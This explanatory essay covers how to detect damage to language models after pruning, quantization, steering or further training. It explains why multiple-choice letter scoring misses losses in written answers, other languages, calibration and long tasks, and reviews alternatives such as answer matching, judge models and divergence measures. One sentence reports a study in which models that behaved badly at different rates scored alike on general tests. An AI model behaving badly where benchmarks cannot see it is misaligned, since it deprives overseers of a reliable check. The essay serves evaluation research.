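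When a program reads the answer from the probabilities the model gives to letters or labels, the model writes nothing, so the score can't show whether its writing has become worse. Some of the clearest evidence comes from pruning, which removes some of a model's weights so that it takes less computing power to run. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and compared its answers to the same questions before and after. The questions were in nine languages, and each came with a passage to use in answering it. The table gives the average accuracy in each answer format. In the last row, the model writes ten answers to each question, with some randomness, and the question counts as correct if at least one of them is right.

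| Format | Original | Pruned |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among four options | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| Writing one answer | 46.9% | 37.8% |
| Writing ten answers | 57.0% | 56.3% |

Pruning lowered the model's above-chance score on multiple choice by about a twentieth and its score on written answers by about a fifth. For 27% of the questions that the original model got right in both formats, the pruned model still chose the correct answer but no longer wrote it. In those cases, the first token of the correct answer had typically dropped from the most probable to the third or fourth most probable. The model normally writes the most probable token, so it started a different answer. The ten-answer score hardly changed, which suggests that the pruned model could still produce most of the correct answers.

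The experiment probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". The second answer is less precise but not false, yet the program marked it wrong because it looked for the wording of the reference answer. The multiple-choice version was also easy, because its wrong options were the correct answers to other questions, so the right option was probably often the only one that appeared in the passage. Wen and colleagues also tried wrong options spelled more like the right one, and the drop was about the same, but those options came from other questions too.

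The pattern also depends on the model. It was even stronger in Mistral-7B and Phi-3-mini than in Qwen3-8B. But in the smaller Qwen3 models, multiple-choice accuracy fell at least as much as written accuracy, relative to how far each could fall. Multiple-choice tests can therefore give adequate warning of damage in some small models, but a researcher can't tell which ones from size alone, because Phi-3-mini is smaller than Qwen3-8B and still showed the pattern more strongly.

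A modified model's longer replies can get worse in ways that short answers don't reveal. When Dutta and colleagues compressed the chat version of Llama-2-70B to 8 and 4 bits, its MMLU accuracy stayed within a point of the original. But its score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades out of 10, fell from 7.43 to 7.06 at 8 bits and 7.02 at 4 bits. The researchers also read the replies. The 4-bit model included books from 1954 when asked to list only those published after 1980, and it capitalised the second word of each sentence when asked to start every sentence with an A. The team selected these examples from about 30 replies with similar problems, so they don't show how common the damage was.

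Models that reason at length can also fail to finish their responses, which letter scoring would miss entirely. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) examines pruned reasoning models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench, a programming test. With 60% of its weights removed, a 7-billion-parameter model completed only 43% of its AIME responses and 34% of its programming responses. Removing half of a smaller model's weights lowered its programming accuracy from 34.5% to 13.4%. Forcing that model to answer after 4,096 tokens raised its accuracy only to 19.2%, so the failure to stop explained only part of the loss.

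All this evidence comes from compressed models. Models given preference training had larger losses on written answers too, but the training also changed how they phrased their replies.

### What the options contribute

Multiple-choice and free-answer results can disagree even for an undamaged model. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-7B difficult mathematics problems with and without options. A program could check the free answers exactly, so the team used its results as a reliable standard. They measured each grading method's agreement with that standard using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

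| Grading method | Agreement with the exact check |
|---|---|
| Full-text scoring, options not in the prompt | 0.07 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Judging each option separately as right or wrong | 0.43 |
| A large model judges the free answer without an answer key | 0.72 |
| A small model compares the free answer with the key | 0.97 |

In about 85% of the disagreements under ordinary multiple choice, the model got the problem right with the options and wrong without them. Options let a model check its result against a list, eliminate implausible answers or guess.

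Giving the model answer options can also reduce the drop that a damage check records. Suppose the original model can work out the answers to 50% of the questions and gets half of the rest right by elimination. It scores 75%. If a modification reduces the share it can work out to 40%, and it still gets half of the rest right by elimination, it scores 70%. Its score falls by only five points, although the share of questions it can work out has fallen by 10.

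Mathematics is an extreme case because there are so many possible wrong numbers. But the difference was also large on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Chandak and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than 20% across the models when they removed the answer options. They compared grading methods, not a model before and after damage, so their result shows that the two formats measure different things, but not how differently the two scores would change after a modification.

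### Room to get worse on easy items

The further ahead the right option is, the more damage a model can suffer before another option overtakes it and the score changes.

The next table shows three invented four-option questions. Each cell gives the probability of the right option, followed by that of the most probable wrong option. Mild damage divides the right option's probability by 3, and severe damage divides it by 30. The four probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 100%.

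| Item | Original | Mild damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% / 5% | 75% / 12.5% | 23% / 38% |
| Moderate | 70% / 15% | 44% / 28% | 7% / 46% |
| Close | 40% / 30% | 18% / 41% | 2% / 49% |

Mild damage changes only the answers to close items, where the model barely prefers the right answer. On a test with 80 easy, 15 moderate and 5 close items, the score would fall from 100% to 95%, even though the model had become less certain of every answer. Severe damage would change every answer. Old, easy tests are therefore good at detecting a collapse but poor at detecting a mild loss.

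Measurements on compressed models fit this account. Dutta and colleagues found that the same 4-bit method flipped 8–16% of answers on MMLU but only 3–6% on PIQA, an easier test of everyday physics.

Real damage is less regular than the damage in the table, so gains on some close items may offset losses on others. A test can therefore miss mild damage on the close items as well as on the easy ones.

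A harder test, where the model's margin is smaller, could catch more of this damage, but a small model may score too little above chance on it to have much to lose. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* treats the score corrected for chance as the most that a model can forget. For Llama-3-8B, this maximum is about 55% on MMLU and 28% on the harder MMLU-Pro.

The most useful level of item difficulty therefore depends on the original model. Scoring each item by the probability the model gives to the right option, as Miller suggests, also avoids much of the problem. In the table, mild damage lowers that probability from 90% to 75% on the easy item.

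### Questions the model may have seen before

MMLU's questions came from free online material, and the test has been public since 2020. A newer model's training data may therefore include some of the questions with their answers. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell how many questions it includes, and the number will differ between models.

A model can still give a memorised answer after losing the ability that the question is meant to test. For example, the Hardy-Weinberg question in MMLU, about carriers of a gene variant, takes several steps to solve. A model that has memorised the question and its answer, 38/400, will get it right even if it can no longer do the calculation.

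Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20 of 100 questions and answers 60 of the other 80 correctly, for a score of 80%. If a modification lowers its accuracy on those 80 questions from 75% to 60% but leaves the memorised answers intact, its score falls to 68%. The 12-point drop in the score understates the 15-point loss on questions the model had not memorised.

Memorisation can also make a score drop when the model has lost no ability. If the modification erased only the memorised answers, the model would have to work out the answers to those 20 questions and would get about 15 right. Its score would fall from 80% to 75% with no change in how well it handles new questions. This could happen in unlearning, where the aim is to remove text the model has memorised.

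To separate the two effects, researchers can write new questions on the same subjects, or change the numbers in old ones so that the remembered answer is wrong. If the modified model's score drops much more on the new versions than on the originals, the model is probably still answering some of the original questions from memory. The new questions must stay private to remain useful.

### Finding the answer without the question

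A model may answer an MMLU question correctly from the options alone, without being shown the question, as with the shortcuts in RACE and OpenBookQA. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed language models only the options, with a few solved examples. In 11 of 12 cases, the models scored significantly higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. Larger models tended to do better.

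Chandak and colleagues later trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to pick the right answer from the options alone. It reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. The options therefore reveal more about the answer in MMLU-Pro, even though it is the harder test. This is probably because GPT-4-Turbo wrote many of MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, which may differ in style from the original ones.

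These figures measure how much information the options contain, but not how much of it a model uses in an ordinary test. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. An undamaged model may not need to exploit the options when it can see the question. Chandak and colleagues cite a follow-up in which Balepur and Rudinger argue that a model able to exploit the options doesn't necessarily do so when it has the question too.

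As with RACE, a damaged model could still rely on the answer options and so lose fewer points. The effect on MMLU is probably modest, since even the specially trained model gained only 14 points.

### Abilities that none of the four tests measures

All four tests are in English, so they can miss damage concentrated in other languages. After Wen and colleagues pruned Qwen3-8B, the accuracy of its written answers fell by 1.1 points in English but 21.3 points in Swahili.

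In a run with shortened passages, adding a solved example to the prompt cut the original model's lead over the pruned one in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5. The example may have shown the pruned model what kind of answer to give. But most people don't begin a conversation with a solved example, so they would experience the larger loss. In SteerScope, too, most steering methods harmed relevance and fluency more in other languages than in English.

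Accuracy scores can miss damage to calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. If a modification raises that probability to 99% but the model is still right only 80% of the time, its accuracy is unchanged, but users can no longer tell from its confidence which answers to doubt. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows a change of this kind. On part of MMLU, GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. Researchers who use letter scoring can check calibration with the data they already have, by grouping the answers by the model's confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

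Some abilities can only be tested with longer tasks. A RACE passage has only a few hundred words, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can find one relevant sentence in a long contract. None of the tests requires tool use, such as running a search, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Small losses matter more in tasks with many steps because errors accumulate. If a task takes 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 82% of its attempts, while one at 97% will finish only 54%. The same two-point loss could look harmless on a set of short questions.

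The tests also show little about how a model behaves outside the subject of its training. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, models that differed in how often they behaved badly had similar scores on most general tests. Behavior can also change in more innocent ways. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, manual inspection found that models trained further on code or mathematics had become worse at following formats, constraints and assigned roles. A multiple-choice test can't show this decline unless the decline interferes with the model's choice of answer.

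### Other measures to run alongside

Researchers now often combine tests like MMLU with measures that cover some of these gaps.

| Measure | What it adds | Main costs and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Whether the model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit | The model has to write full responses, and the program checks their form, not their quality |
| Mathematics and programming tests | Whether a series of steps leads to a correct result | Responses can be long, and some tests have few items |
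| Answer matching | Whether the model can produce an answer without seeing options | It needs a second model and questions with one clear answer |
| Judged open-ended answers | Whether replies are fluent, relevant and useful | The judge makes mistakes, and its scores are noisy |
| Divergence between the two models | How much the model has changed on ordinary text, even where its choices stay the same | It needs both models' probabilities and doesn't show whether a change is harmful |

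The difference in compute comes mainly from how much the model writes. In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues let the model generate up to 1,024 tokens for each IFEval or mathematics item, while their version of MMLU required no generated text.

IFEval is most useful after training that changes how a model responds, such as Kim and colleagues' preference training. SteerScope uses the strict version, which counts a response as correct only if it obeys every instruction in the prompt. A nonsensical response can still pass if it has the required length or format.

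Mathematics and programming tests also check the content, and a program can still grade them. They are sensitive because one wrong step can make the whole answer wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that two compression methods flipped 12–30% of answers to school mathematics problems but only 2–4% of answers to trivia questions. The difficulty has to suit the model. Yang and colleagues steered two small Gemma models and used only the easiest level of their mathematics test, which leaves such models' scores more room to drop.

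### Grading free answers

The method that did best in Chandak and colleagues' comparison was one they call answer matching. The model under test answers a question without being shown any options, and a second model judges whether the answer means the same as the answer key. They checked the method against human grades for 800 responses from each of two tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Even small recent models, used as the second model, agreed with the human graders almost as well as the graders agreed with each other.

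Chandak and colleagues report that answer matching costs no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when they had options to consider. In that comparison, the model writes out its reasoning in both cases. But a damage check that uses letter scoring generates no text, so switching to answer matching would make it more expensive.

Many existing questions are also unsuitable, either because they make no sense without the options ("Which of the following is true?") or because they have several good answers. Removing such questions cut the team's datasets by more than half and left a larger share of science and mathematics questions. The team did not test whether a model could get wrong answers marked correct by giving vague or multiple answers. This could affect a damage check if a modification makes the model hedge more.

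Open-ended requests often have no answer key, so researchers ask a judge model to rate the replies. SteerScope's ratings of fluency, relevance and concept expression follow a method that earlier researchers had compared with human ratings. In that comparison, five people each rated 30 steered replies. The judge's ratings matched people's about as well as people's ratings matched each other, with correlations of 0.58 and 0.57. This agreement is only moderate, so a researcher needs many replies to get a stable average.

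A judge can be too lenient when assessing facts. When Chandak and colleagues tested two leading models as judges, more than 80% of the models' errors were accepting wrong answers. Ratings can also move in the wrong direction by chance. Dutta and colleagues found that one compressed version of Llama-2-13B scored 6.86 on MT-Bench while the original scored 6.52, a difference they attribute to noise in the grading.

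### Comparing the models' probabilities

Divergence needs neither questions nor an answer key. The researcher gives both models the same text and compares the probabilities they assign to every possible next token. If *p*(*v*) is the original model's probability for token *v* and *q*(*v*) is the modified model's, two common measures are

total variation = ½ × the sum over all tokens of |*p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)|

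KL divergence = the sum over all tokens of *p*(*v*) × log(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

Total variation and KL divergence are both zero if the two models' probabilities are identical. The researcher averages each measure over all positions in the text. If we treat the four options as the only tokens, mild damage gives a total variation of 0.15 and a KL divergence of about 0.07 on the easy item in the earlier table, although the model still chooses the right answer.

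Divergence can reveal changes that don't show up in perplexity. Perplexity depends on an average of log-probabilities, so a rise on one token can offset a fall on another. As Dutta and colleagues point out, noise that is equally likely to raise or lower each log-probability leaves perplexity roughly the same, even if it makes the model's writing worse. Ranking their compressed models by KL divergence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the number of flips on MMLU.

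Total variation is easier to interpret than KL divergence. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, made 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models and counted how often the most probable next token changed. The share of changed tokens was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times in 95% of cases. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore means about 4% of next-token choices have changed.

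KL divergence is harder to interpret. For small disturbances it grows with the square of the change, so four times the divergence means only about twice as many changed tokens. The conversion from divergence to changed tokens also varies up to fourfold between models and kinds of text. Felicio compared pairs of compressed models across different models and texts, where one had at least 10% more changed tokens than the other. KL divergence ranked 11% of the pairs in the wrong order, while total variation did so for only 1%. KL divergence is still useful for comparing modifications of one model on the same text.

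Computing either measure requires running both models over the text once, without generating anything. Felicio used only the original model's 64 most probable tokens, with all the others grouped together, and obtained almost the same values as with the whole vocabulary. Storing the probabilities therefore need not take much space. The method requires access to these probabilities, which developers of commercial models may not provide.

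The main weakness of divergence is that, like the flip rate, it doesn't distinguish improvement from damage. After preference training, a large divergence on requests for advice may be what the developers wanted. Felicio studied only compression and similar disturbances, so the conversion from total variation to changed tokens may not hold after such training. A researcher can learn more by measuring divergence separately on text related and unrelated to the training goal, then reading what the model writes on the unrelated subjects where divergence is largest.
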